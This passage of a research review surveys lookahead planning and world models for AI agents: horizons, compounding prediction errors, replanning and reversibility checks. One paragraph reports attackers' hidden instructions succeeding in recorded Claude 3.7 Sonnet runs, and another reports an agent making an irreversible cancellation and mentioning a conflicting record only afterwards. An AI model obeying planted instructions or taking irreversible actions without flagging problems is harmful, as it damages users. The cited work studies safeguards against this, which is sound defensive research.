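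In the next stage, the agent attempted computer tasks and GPT-4o compared its written predictions with what happened. If the agent had planned to copy a file into a folder that didn't exist, GPT-4o might write that the agent should check for the folder first. The agent learned to produce these critiques itself, and then trained on its successful attempts. The team tested it on 174 tasks adapted from OSWorld, including 51 in two programs that it had not trained on:

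| Agent | Correct predictions | Success, average of three runs | Solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 22.6% | 35.6% |
| Imitation, then successful attempts | 46.6% | 23.2% | 38.5% |
| Imitation, then critiques and successful attempts | 55.7% | 26.6% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 31.2% | 44.8% |

Both additions used the same 35 successful attempts, so the difference between them comes from the critiques. Critiques improved prediction by nine points and average success by 3.4 points. The gain in success is smaller than the margin of about five points. R1 predicted slightly less accurately than the best trained agent but succeeded more often on average.

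The team also replaced the critiques with other exercises. Training the agent to predict the full next screen, as text, gave 25.9 per cent success. Predicting only the changes gave 23.2 per cent, the same as no prediction exercise. In Chae's web agent, predicted changes worked better than predicted pages. The results are compatible because Chae's critic had to read the prediction before every action, whereas here prediction is only a training exercise and a full screen may teach the agent more about the program. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of tasks in a different operating system, full-screen prediction did best, with 34.9 per cent against 28.4 per cent without it.

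Yu and colleagues conclude that simulation is the central part of R1's reasoning. An agent that imitated the shortened texts did about as well (22.6 per cent success) as one that imitated R1's full texts (20.9 per cent), and wrote about half as much. But the shortened texts kept other reasoning as well as the predictions. Success fell to 17.1 per cent when the team removed R1's reasoning entirely, but this doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing the predictions. The team could have measured that by removing only the predictions.

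### Dyna-Mind

An agent that imitates R1 also learns R1's wrong predictions. In *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an independent language model scored R1's predictions from 0 to 1, and R1 averaged 0.93 in Sokoban but only 0.36 in ALFWorld. *Dyna-Mind* therefore built its training texts from real outcomes. At each step in ALFWorld, a program tried 24 continuations of up to two actions in the environment, and a trained critic scored them. DeepSeek-V3 then summarised a selection of these continuations and merged the summaries into one piece of reasoning that considers the options and picks a plan. Qwen2.5-7B learned to write such reasoning without running the search. As with Zou's critic, only training requires an environment that can return to earlier states.

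The second stage is reinforcement learning with an extra exercise. The agent writes a plan, the program executes it, and the agent rewrites its reasoning after seeing the real results. Training then makes successful rewritten reasoning more likely even when the agent hasn't seen those results. These are the scores for the 7B agent on ALFWorld tasks similar to its training tasks:

| Training | Prediction score | Success |
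|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 35.4% |
| Imitating R1 | 0.34 | 59.4% |
| Imitating the search summaries | 0.37 | 78.9% |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 87.0% |
| The same, then the extra exercise | 0.43 | 92.5% |

To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained on the same number of attempts from each source, about 200, and used only tasks that every source had solved. Training on the search summaries still produced a far better agent than training on R1's texts.

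Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better simulation, but their measurements support this only in part. Success rose by 33 points between the imitation of R1 and the final agent, while the prediction score rose from 0.34 to 0.43. Most of the gain probably came from something else the agent learned from the search, such as which actions tend to work in a household. The extra exercise gives stronger evidence for their explanation, because it improved both prediction and success compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

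The method also helped on AndroidWorld, where agents operate a virtual phone. A 32B agent succeeded on 24.2 per cent of tasks after imitation, 27.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 31.8 with the extra exercise.

### Imitating the form of a prediction

A model can learn to write text that looks like a prediction without getting better at predicting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, call this the format-capability gap. They fine-tuned Youtu-LLM-2B, a small model trained on agent tasks, to write a forecast and a percentage chance of success before each action. It followed the format 99.9 per cent of the time on questions that require searching Wikipedia. Its average score was 37.4 per cent, compared with 38.2 for a version without forecasts. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 47.0 with forecasts and 46.1 without. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B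 also followed the format almost perfectly but showed no consistent gain.

These results show that the forecasts didn't help, but not that they were wrong. To show that, the paper gives examples of invented or incorrect forecasts, without measuring how often they occurred.

The team's solution is to teach prediction much earlier and on a far larger scale, in three stages:

1. During an additional phase of pre-training on 200 billion tokens of agent runs, forecasts appear before some of the actions. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them after seeing how each run continued, with placeholders such as "a candidate name" in place of the facts the agent had yet to find.
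2. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples teaches the model to write a forecast in a fixed format before it acts.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, forecasts whose keywords later turn up in the run, and accurate estimates of success.

The estimate works like a value $Q$ written out in words. If the model states a probability $q$ and the result $I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the estimate is

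$$R=I-(q-I)^2.$$

An estimate of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the answer is correct and −0.81 if it is wrong. An estimate of 0.5 scores 0.75 or −0.25. The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of success. This correction matters because the early estimates are unreliable. DeepSeek's prompt described each run as a verified path to success, which probably raised its estimates.

The controls vary one stage at a time. All the versions below include reinforcement learning, and the maths scores come from three years of the AIME, an American school competition:

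| Additional pre-training | Written before each action | Reinforcement learning | Search | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | No forecast | Ordinary | 46.1% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary runs | Forecast and estimate | Ordinary | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| Runs with forecasts | No forecast | Ordinary | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Runs with forecasts | Forecast only | Ordinary | 48.7% | 27.7% |
| Runs with forecasts | Forecast and estimate | Ordinary | 49.1% | 28.4% |
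| Runs with forecasts | Forecast and estimate | With rewards for the forecast | 50.6% | 29.5% |

On search questions, writing forecasts added 3.9 points after pre-training with forecasts, but only 0.9 points after ordinary pre-training. Pre-training with forecasts didn't help an agent that never wrote any. This supports the claim that the model needs both the ability to forecast and the format for writing forecasts. The margin of error is roughly three points, judging by the apparent size of the test sets, so the effects of the written estimate and the extra rewards are less certain. In mathematics, the whole method gained only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues tested the full method only on the 2B model, because the early stage is expensive and suitable checkpoints of the other models weren't available.

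After fine-tuning, forecasts lengthened the agent's output by 18.5 per cent on search questions and 3.2 per cent in mathematics, which takes far less computation than sampling and simulating several candidates. However, the agent writes only one plan with one estimate, so it has no alternatives to compare. The program executes the action the agent writes, even if the agent gave its plan a 20 per cent chance of success.

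## How far ahead to look

A longer horizon lets a planner account for delayed consequences, but each extra prediction can be wrong, and later predictions build on earlier ones. A planner can use a shorter horizon if it has a good estimate of the value of the last predicted state.

Suppose the world model in the hotel example describes the booking page but leaves out the cancellation terms. The agent then finds the 40 euro fee only if it also simulates pressing the cancel button. A judge that has learned how often free cancellation ends shortly before a stay could lower the plan's score without that second prediction.

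The best horizon therefore depends on both the simulator and the judge, as some invented numbers illustrate. The judge's own error is how far off its score would be, on a scale of 0 to 100, if it saw the true page after $H$ steps. This error falls as $H$ increases because success and failure are easier to recognise near the end of a task. The simulator's wrong predictions add a second error, which grows with $H$.

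| $H$ | Judge's own error | Error from predictions | Total | Total if prediction errors halve | Total if the judge's errors halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 22 | 5 | 27 | 24.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 17 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 37 | 26 | 29.5 |

With the original simulator and judge, the agent should look one step ahead. Looking two steps ahead becomes worthwhile if the simulator is replaced with a better one. If the judge is improved instead, the agent no longer needs to simulate.

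### Planning with an inaccurate model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They controlled the horizon through the discount factor $\gamma$, with which a planner looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps and 0.99 to about 100. They estimated models of small decision problems from limited data, planned with various discount factors, and measured how well each plan did in the true problem. With little data, a planner did best with a lower discount factor than the one used to measure its results. With more data, the model became more accurate and the best horizon grew.

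They explain this as a form of overfitting. A planner with a longer horizon can choose among more policies, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Their upper limit on the planner's loss has two parts. One is the loss from ignoring late rewards, which shrinks as the horizon grows. The other is the loss from the model's errors, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations per action.

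Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about learned simulators for robots in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their method trains a policy on simulated experience, but it starts every rollout from a state the robot actually visited and stops after a few steps. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. These rollouts supplied training data rather than choosing actions, but the problem has the same cause. Similarly, WebDreamer did worse with a horizon of three than with one or two.

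### How prediction errors compound

If each predicted step has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, a rollout of $H$ steps is entirely correct with probability $0.9^H$, which is 73 per cent for three steps and 35 per cent for ten. At 99 per cent per step, a ten-step rollout is entirely correct 90 per cent of the time.

For text, assuming that errors are independent can overstate how often rollouts fail, because errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar places. Suppose a simulator is right 99 per cent of the time on half of all websites and 81 per cent on the other half. Its average is still 90 per cent, but 51 per cent of its ten-step rollouts contain no error, because about nine in ten rollouts on the easier sites are error-free. Many errors, such as an invented product name, are also harmless.

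The assumption can also be too optimistic. Researchers usually measure the 90 per cent on recorded runs, where a real page precedes every prediction and a competent agent chose every action. In a rollout, the simulator has to predict the results of imagined actions, some of which no competent agent would take. An accurate short description can still omit a detail that the next prediction needs. The formula also estimates only how many rollouts are free of errors, not how bad the others become. After one wrong page, the imagined agent chooses actions that suit that page, and the rollout can reach pages that the real website would never show.

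### Long rollouts in text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how far such rollouts can be trusted. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of GPT-4o's runs in each environment to predict the next observation. Seven agents then carried out whole tasks with these models simulating the environments, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real ones. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment from the start. TextWorld, in the table below, is a set of text adventure games.

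| Environment | Next state exactly right (Qwen) | Consistency ratio, Qwen | Consistency ratio, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Single-step accuracy is a poor guide to the ratio. The simulators were less accurate in TextWorld than in WebShop, partly because TextWorld can describe one state in several ways and the test accepted only one wording, but they were more consistent in TextWorld. The TextWorld tasks were also easy, since the agents solved 99 per cent of them in the real games.

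The independence formula overstates the harm done by errors in WebShop. If each step is right 79 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that only about 8 per cent of 11-step rollouts will be free of errors. Yet plans made inside the Qwen simulator succeeded two-thirds as often as plans made in the real shop, so many of the errors can't have mattered. Most of the harmful ones came from search results, which the simulator has to invent. When the rollouts started from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

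A ratio near 1 can hide errors in individual rollouts. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46 per cent of its tasks according to the Qwen simulator, but 58 per cent when the researchers replayed its actions. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task according to the simulator, but only 69 per cent on replay. Overestimating success is the worse error for a planner, because it makes a bad plan look good.

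The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld simulators also received a full description of the starting state. An agent in an unfamiliar house would lack this information because it can't see what is inside a closed drawer before opening it.

Language models without this training predict much less accurately. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77 per cent of ALFWorld states exactly. If errors at each step were independent, 46 per cent of its three-step rollouts would be correct, compared with more than 99 per cent for the trained Qwen model. By Jiang's argument, an agent should plan over a shorter horizon when its simulator lacks this training.

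A simulator's accuracy also depends on which agent is acting. In ScienceWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised this to 0.81, though the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75. A planner needs a simulator trained on varied behavior, because it compares good candidate actions with bad ones and has to predict the results of both.

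Even in WebShop, a single prediction just before buying can be useful. Buying a product ends the task, so Li and colleagues had the agent simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two such checks per task, all seven agents improved. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, and the others gained between one and six points. Three of the seven agents did worse when allowed up to 50 checks than when allowed two, and a fourth did equally well with either limit. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's history and lead it into situations the simulator predicts less well.

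### Choosing the horizon at each step

An agent with a fixed horizon simulates as many steps before opening a drawer as before an action that could ruin the task. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps to simulate before each action, from zero to five in ALFWorld and from zero to eight in ScienceWorld. The agent imagines its next actions and their results, looks for problems in the imagined run, and picks a real action. It imagines only one run per decision, so it does not compare candidates.

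In the version without training, the agent's language model simply names a number of steps. This is ITP-I, one of the older methods in the WorldEvolver experiments. The trained version, ITP-R, adds a small predictor of the best horizon. Its first training labels come from expert runs. If $a^*_t$ is the expert's action in state $s_t$ and $\hat\tau^{(k)}_t$ is a simulated run of $k$ steps, the label is

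$$\tilde K_t=\arg\max_k\left[\log p(a^*_t\mid s_t,\hat\tau^{(k)}_t)-\lambda k\right].$$

The label is the horizon that makes the agent most likely to choose the expert's action, after a penalty of $\lambda$ for each simulated step. The simulated runs follow the expert's actions, so they may reveal which action the expert chose and make simulation look more useful than it is. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both the agent's actions and its choice of horizon, again with a penalty for each simulated step.

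Liu and colleagues found that imagined states in ALFWorld became less accurate with depth. With a fixed horizon, success peaked at three steps, although tasks averaged eight, and then declined while the computation required kept growing. An agent that adapted its horizon succeeded more often and used fewer tokens. It also did better than agents that picked a horizon at random before each action, so the benefit comes from fitting the horizon to the situation and not just from varying it.

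How much simulation itself contributes is less clear. These are success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B:

| Agent | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| Several candidates, no simulation | 36.4% | 78.1% |
| MCTS with the same simulator | 25.0% | not reported |
| Imagine-then-Plan before reinforcement learning | not applicable | 71.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% | 88.6% |

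An untrained agent that chose among several candidates on a similar compute budget made most of the same gain. The remaining difference of five points is within the margin of error of about 11. The trained agent beat candidate selection by ten points, which exceeds the margin of error for that comparison, but before reinforcement learning it did barely better than the reactive agent, which had only imitated experts. No agent in the comparisons had the same reinforcement learning without simulation, so the last 17 points could come largely from better training of the agent's actions. The trained agent took a median of 14 seconds per step, including about eight for simulation.

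An agent can make each prediction more accurate instead of adjusting the horizon. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) presents LWM-Planner, which does this by learning from earlier attempts without retraining the language model. After each episode, it extracts short facts from what happened and keeps those that pass a check against observed outcomes. In FrozenLake, for example, a fact might record which square contains a hole. The planner then adds the facts to the prompts used to propose actions, predict the next state and estimate its value. It chains these one-step predictions, up to a fixed depth, to compare several possible futures.

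Holt and colleagues argue that facts should help because they lower the error of each prediction and let the agent distinguish situations that look identical in its recent history. In versions of FrozenLake, a small survival game and ALFWorld, LWM-Planner earned more reward than both reactive agents and agents that searched without the facts. Holt and colleagues conclude that extra search is most useful when it draws on facts from experience, though they don't claim a formal guarantee. Their conclusion fits Jiang's result.

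### Short-run rewards and terminal values

An exact simulator removes prediction errors, leaving only the problem of how to score rollouts. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score them in Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and crafts tools. The player was a conventional reinforcement-learning policy, not a language model. Every 50 steps, the program copied the game, let the policy play seven continuations of 20 steps each, and resumed from the end of the one with the best score.

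| How the program chose | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| No branching | 32.09 |
| At random | 32.00 |
| Reward over the 20 steps | 35.40 |
| GPT-4o's comparison of written summaries | 35.84 |
| Reward over the 20 steps plus terminal value | 36.21 |

Scoring by short-run reward alone achieved 80 per cent of the best method's gain. The difference between the terminal value and GPT-4o's comparison was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o had no training on the game, but its summaries included the reward from each continuation, so it didn't have to judge the continuations from events alone.

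In 61 per cent of the logged Craftax decisions, all seven continuations earned the same short-run reward, but their terminal values nearly always differed. A web agent faces such ties in short-run reward at almost every decision, because its only reward comes at the end. The logs are not enough to determine whether choosing by terminal value in these cases raised the final reward.

Most of the gain in Craftax came from luck rather than better actions. In 85 per cent of decisions, all seven continuations began with the same action and differed later, mainly because of chance events in the game. The program kept the luckiest continuation. When Admoni and colleagues gave all the continuations the same chance events, the average reward fell to 31.53, slightly below the result without branching. An MPC controller can't keep a lucky simulation because it has to carry out the action in the real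 world. Admoni and colleagues calculate that a planner that kept only the best first action would have captured about 11 per cent of the gain within the 20 steps.

The researchers also varied the horizon, using a weaker policy. Extending the horizon from 10 to 20 steps widened the gap between the best continuation and the average one, whether the program compared 3, 5, 7 or 11 continuations. Extending it from 20 to 40 steps widened the gap further in two of those four cases, left it unchanged in one and narrowed it in the other. So even without prediction errors, looking further ahead did not reliably increase the potential gain from selecting the best continuation.

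Looking ahead selectively was worthwhile, as in *Imagine-then-Plan*. A simple model predicted from the current state how much the continuations would differ, and the program branched only where the predicted difference was large. This kept 69 per cent of the gain with 48 per cent of the branching.

### Fewer, larger steps

A planner can also look further ahead by making each step larger. Suppose a task takes 100 small actions and a simulator predicts each with 99 per cent accuracy. If errors are independent, the whole rollout is correct 37 per cent of the time. With five large steps covering the same task, that figure rises to 59 per cent even if accuracy per step falls to 90 per cent.

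*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes such a planner, built at Meta for everyday activities such as cooking. It plans in words rather than in hand movements or video frames. A step might be "preheat the skillet on the stove", followed by a description of what changes, for instance that the skillet is now hot and ready for the eggs. The planner learned from 180,000 videos, which other models had turned into written goals, actions and changes of state, and from a large set of reasoning texts in the same form. The average plan in its training data has about five steps.

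The system can write a single plan straight away, or it can write several, predict their effects and let a critic choose. The critic is a small language model that gives each plan a cost, with lower costs for plans closer to the goal. It learned from ranked pairs that needed no human labels. Starting from part of a plan, the researchers added either the correct next steps or steps from an unrelated task, and they also shuffled the order of the steps. The critic has to give the better plan of each pair a lower cost, and its penalty is

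$$\max(0,\,1+C_{\text{better}}-C_{\text{worse}})^2,$$

which is zero once the worse plan costs at least one point more.

To test the critic, the team appended irrelevant steps to complete plans and checked whether the critic assigned the lowest cost to the point where the goal had been reached. It did so in 97 per cent of plans from the team's own data, compared with 67 per cent for the best existing model they tried. On plans from other collections, the two were almost equal, at 50 and 49 per cent. Removing the predicted changes of state lowered the critic's accuracy from 97 to 88 per cent on the team's data and from 90 to 64 per cent on kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, so the critic did use those descriptions. But the critic was trained mostly on easy contrasts, and a step from an unrelated task is much easier to spot than a plausible step with a hidden drawback.

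Chen and colleagues report that choosing among 20 plans raised the system's score in human comparisons by 27 per cent over its fast mode, from 992 to 1,261 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. But by their description, the plans that scored 992 were the ones the critic had ranked worst. The result shows that people tend to agree with the critic, but not that search improves on the first plan the system would write.

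Tests of how well the system predicts the next steps in instructional videos also allow a check of the independence assumption. COIN and CrossTask are two collections of such videos:

| Videos | Steps to predict | Single steps correct | Whole plan correct if steps were independent | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | 3 | 50.1% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| COIN | 4 | 46.7% | 4.8% | 19.4% |
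| CrossTask | 3 | 36.4% | 4.8% | 13.5% |
| CrossTask | 4 | 33.6% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Whole plans were correct two to six times as often as they would be if errors at each step were independent, probably because some activities are easy to recognise and a system that recognises the activity gets most of the steps right. Adding one more step still lowered the share of correct plans by about a third in COIN and nearly half in CrossTask. These systems predict what a person will do next, whereas a web simulator predicts how a website will respond, so its errors could cluster differently.

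An agent that plans in large steps leaves the details to whoever carries them out. In the hotel task, "cancel the booking" is one step, and "the booking is cancelled" correctly predicts its result. Neither mentions the 40-euro fee, so the planner would miss it even after predicting the task through to the end.

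## How often to replan

An agent that fails to predict a 40-euro booking fee can still respond to it if it sees the fee on the real page and replans before confirming the booking. Model predictive control (MPC) replans after every action, so each plan starts from the observed state instead of a predicted one. If a robot's simulator misjudges every movement by 2 cm in the same direction, carrying out ten movements from one plan leaves the robot 20 cm from its predicted position. Measuring its position and replanning after each movement keeps the error from growing beyond 2 cm.

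The later part of a plan can therefore be quite wrong without doing much harm. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated agent that had to go through a doorway into another room. The world model predicted the first part of the route well, but then predicted that the agent would be stuck against the wall when it actually went through the door. A controller that replans after the first part never executes the rest of that plan.

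Feedback helps an agent correct its plan only if it reveals the problem. Suppose an agent cancels a hotel booking. If the confirmation page doesn't mention the cancellation fee and the hotel charges it a week later, the agent has no reason to change its plan. Feedback can also come too late. If the 40-euro fee first appears on the page after the agent clicks the cancel button, replanning from that page can't prevent the charge.

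### Leaving a solvable problem for the next step

Suppose a car that can't swerve is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 70 metres away, and its planner looks two seconds ahead. Holding that speed for two seconds covers 60 metres, so the plan breaks no constraint. But the car can slow down by at most 6 metres per second each second, so it needs 75 metres to stop and will hit the wall whatever it does. The planner will detect this only when it has no valid plan left.

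Control engineers therefore want recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it must still have one after the planner executes the first action. They usually secure this with a terminal constraint, a condition on the last state of every plan. In this example, each plan would have to end with enough room left to brake, which would have forced the car to slow down earlier. At the next step, the rest of the old plan followed by more braking is then always a valid plan. This guarantee requires an accurate model, so the engineer has to add a safety margin if the road may be wetter than modeled.

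For a language agent, the equivalent rule would require every plan to end either with the task completed as the user wanted or in a state from which the agent can still get back to safety. For example, the agent could save a copy of a file before deleting it, or stop at the confirmation page before sending a payment and let the user decide. The rule would lack the control engineer's guarantee, because nobody knows a limit on the errors in a language model's predictions.

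### Checking whether an action can be undone

WebOperator's check for destructive browser requests is one safeguard of this kind. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more general one for agents that use software tools. Their program uses a set of rules to assign each tool call to one of five classes. These range from calls that only read data to calls that send content to outsiders, and any unrecognised call goes in the highest class. The program prompts the user before a call in the top three classes goes ahead.

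An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if three conditions hold, and a payment fails two of them:

| Condition | Deleting a private file after saving a copy | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A full record of the earlier state exists | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can restore that state without anyone's help | Yes | No, the recipient or the bank must return the money |
| No outsider has seen or acted on the change | Yes | No |

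Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of them, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The program would have prompted the user before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data would have done so in 18. The program would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data the agent has already read. On 1,209 harmless runs, each would have prompted the user about 1.6 times per run. No agent ran with the check switched on, so the results don't show how agents or users would respond to it.

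The classes also depend on judgement. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the existing classes. Even a saved copy has limits, since restoring one in the file tests also erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a check that works out how to reverse a proposed tool call and shows the recovery steps before anyone approves the call. The paper contrasts this with SagaLLM (2025), which prepares compensating actions in advance but runs them only after a failure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each action a reversibility class and each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the tools the task uses, so a developer can calculate it before the agent starts.

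Some language models are already less likely to go ahead with an irreversible action, even without such a check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents with tools that returned truncated output. In one condition, four of the agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another condition, Qwen3.5-27B's final message mentioned a second matching record in 63 per cent of the runs in which it made an irreversible cancellation, too late to prevent the cancellation.

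### A deadline that keeps moving

Frequent replanning can also keep a planner from finishing. Suppose it looks five steps ahead and gives the top score to any plan that reaches the goal by the fifth step. If it picks a slow plan, executes the first step, and then plans again with five new steps, the goal can stay five steps away indefinitely. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in an early version of their controller and call it horizon-reset procrastination.

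The controller is a neural network that plans five blocks of five movements each. It drafts a plan, runs it through a fixed world model and revises it three times. In the PushT task, it has to push a T-shaped object into a target position. The original training objective mainly penalised the predicted distance to the goal at the end of the fifth block, even when the goal was only one block away. These are the success rates on 50 tasks, with the cross-entropy method (CEM), a planner that repeatedly samples action sequences around the best ones so far, for comparison:

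| Planner | Replanning after every block | Replanning after five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 52% | 88% |
| Corrected objective | 94% | 88% |
| CEM | 34% | 90% |

With the original objective, the controller did much worse when it replanned more often. Giving it four times as many movements didn't help. To explain this, the researchers fitted a formula to the remaining distance $D_n$ after each replan:

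$$D_{n+1}=cD_n+b.$$

If $c$ is below 1, the distance settles at $b/(1-c)$. The original controller had $c=0.579$ and $b=0.041$, so its distance settled at about 0.10, apparently too far from the target to count as a success. With the corrected controller, the distance settled at about 0.04.

The correction uses the fact that the training goals come from recorded runs. The researchers know how many blocks, $q$, each recorded run took to reach its goal, and they penalise the predicted distance $d_j$ after block $j$ as follows:

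$$\mathcal{L}=d_q+\frac{\lambda_h}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H}d_j.$$

The first term rewards arriving on time, and the second rewards staying at the goal. When $q=H$, the second term is zero. For a goal one block away, a slow plan had predicted distances of 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014, while a fast plan reached 0.015 after the first block and stayed close to that. Both ended at 0.014, so a penalty on the final distance alone could not distinguish them. With $\lambda_h=0.5$, the new penalty is 0.106 for the slow plan and 0.022 for the fast one. The controller does not receive $q$ when it is in use.

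In further tests, the arrival term alone accounted for the improvement in success. The paper's headline success rate of 98 per cent comes from one of eleven sets of 50 tasks. The researchers chose that set because it had the best pair of results across the two replanning intervals. With replanning after every block, the average over all eleven sets was still 94.5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues did not establish why CEM also did worse with frequent replanning. A search that scores only the end of each plan could have the same fault.

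All four of their test tasks are simulated control problems, but a language agent could procrastinate for the same reason. Suppose WebDreamer simulates three steps and its judge gives 1.0 to every rollout that completes the task. A rollout that finishes on the first step then ties with one that finishes on the third. If the agent picks the slower one, it can face the same tie after every real action and keep putting off the finish. A discount factor below 1, or a small penalty per step, would break the tie. A one-step horizon would prevent it, because only an action that finishes the task immediately would get the full score.

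In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure in language agents. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5 per cent of tasks when it planned one step at a time, and in 5.9 per cent when it wrote a full plan first. Those agents were often stuck on a call that had failed, whereas Bansal's controller was putting off a goal it could reach. To test for procrastination, a researcher could record the estimated number of steps remaining in each new plan and check whether it stays the same while nothing is blocking the agent.

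### Replanning only when predictions fail

Replanning after every action also takes a lot of computation, much of it unnecessary when events go as predicted. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, keep the current plan until the observed state differs too much from the predicted one. The allowed difference is

$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\epsilon_0\,e^{-\alpha_\delta\bar d_{t+1}}\,e^{-\alpha_L\bar L_t}.$$

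Here $\bar d$ is the recent average gap between prediction and observation. $\bar L$ estimates sensitivity, or how much the state changes for an action of a given size. The constants $\epsilon_0$, $\alpha_\delta$ and $\alpha_L$ set the starting tolerance and how fast it shrinks. When a robot arm opened a door, for example, small movements near the hinge turned the door a long way, so the program replanned more often there.

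The theory behind the rule concerns regret, here the extra cost of an episode compared with a plan made with perfect foresight. If the controller replans every $m$ steps, its regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{P\,C^*}+P,\qquad P=m\,\big(L^{(m)}\big)^2E,$$

where $C^*$ is the cost of the perfect plan and $E$ measures the total prediction error. $L^{(m)}$ is the largest factor by which the system can amplify an error within $m$ steps. If each step multiplies an error by 1.5, the factor in front of $E$ rises from 2.25 with replanning at every step to about 103 with replanning every four. A fixed tolerance $\epsilon$ avoids the exponential growth, but over $T$ steps it adds terms proportional to $\epsilon E$ and $\epsilon^2T$. These bounds hold only if prediction errors are small enough to keep the system near the best path.

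In experiments, AdaReP needed far fewer model queries than replanning at every step:

| Test | Fewer queries | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated desk tasks, first video model | 59.2% | Success at most 2 points lower |
| Simulated desk tasks, second video model | 34.9% | Success at most 2 points lower |
| 30 simulated control tasks | 54.5% | About the same average score |
| Real robot arm | over 80% | 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 |

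The savings shrank when the researchers blurred the camera images, because the program mistook image noise for a failed prediction.

Cheng and colleagues did not test AdaReP on language agents, which would need a different way to measure disagreement between prediction and observation. A simple measure of text difference would trigger replanning when the prediction and the observation described the same booking page in mostly different words, and it might miss an unexpected fee that changed only one line.

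A more limited version works for language agents that cooperate with a partner. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. A language model chooses a skill, such as chopping, that takes several steps to carry out. A separate program estimates which skill the partner is carrying out. The agent interrupts its own skill only if that estimate was stable and confident and the partner then does something unlikely for someone carrying out the estimated skill.

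In one setting, Goel's agent earned an average reward of 1,533 with two replans per episode. Replanning every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 replans, and letting a language-model judge decide when to replan earned 1,480 with 119. Across nine settings, Goel's agent always replanned least, but it had the highest reward in only three. Rewards varied so much between runs that most of the differences in reward are uncertain, so the method's savings in computation are clearer than any improvement in play.

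Robots directed by language models can save even more calls. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language model plans for a simulated robot arm and replans when progress signals indicate a need. This took 0.2 to 2 calls per episode, compared with 57 to 110 when the model checked the robot every five steps. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that replanning also gets slower during a task because the prompt includes a growing history. Its controller determines when to replan and limits the tokens and time for each call.

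### Planning at every step in language agents

In research on language agents, planning often means writing a plan before acting, without comparing candidates. An agent that skips this step still reads the latest observation before choosing an action, whereas a robot that skips replanning carries out movements it chose earlier.

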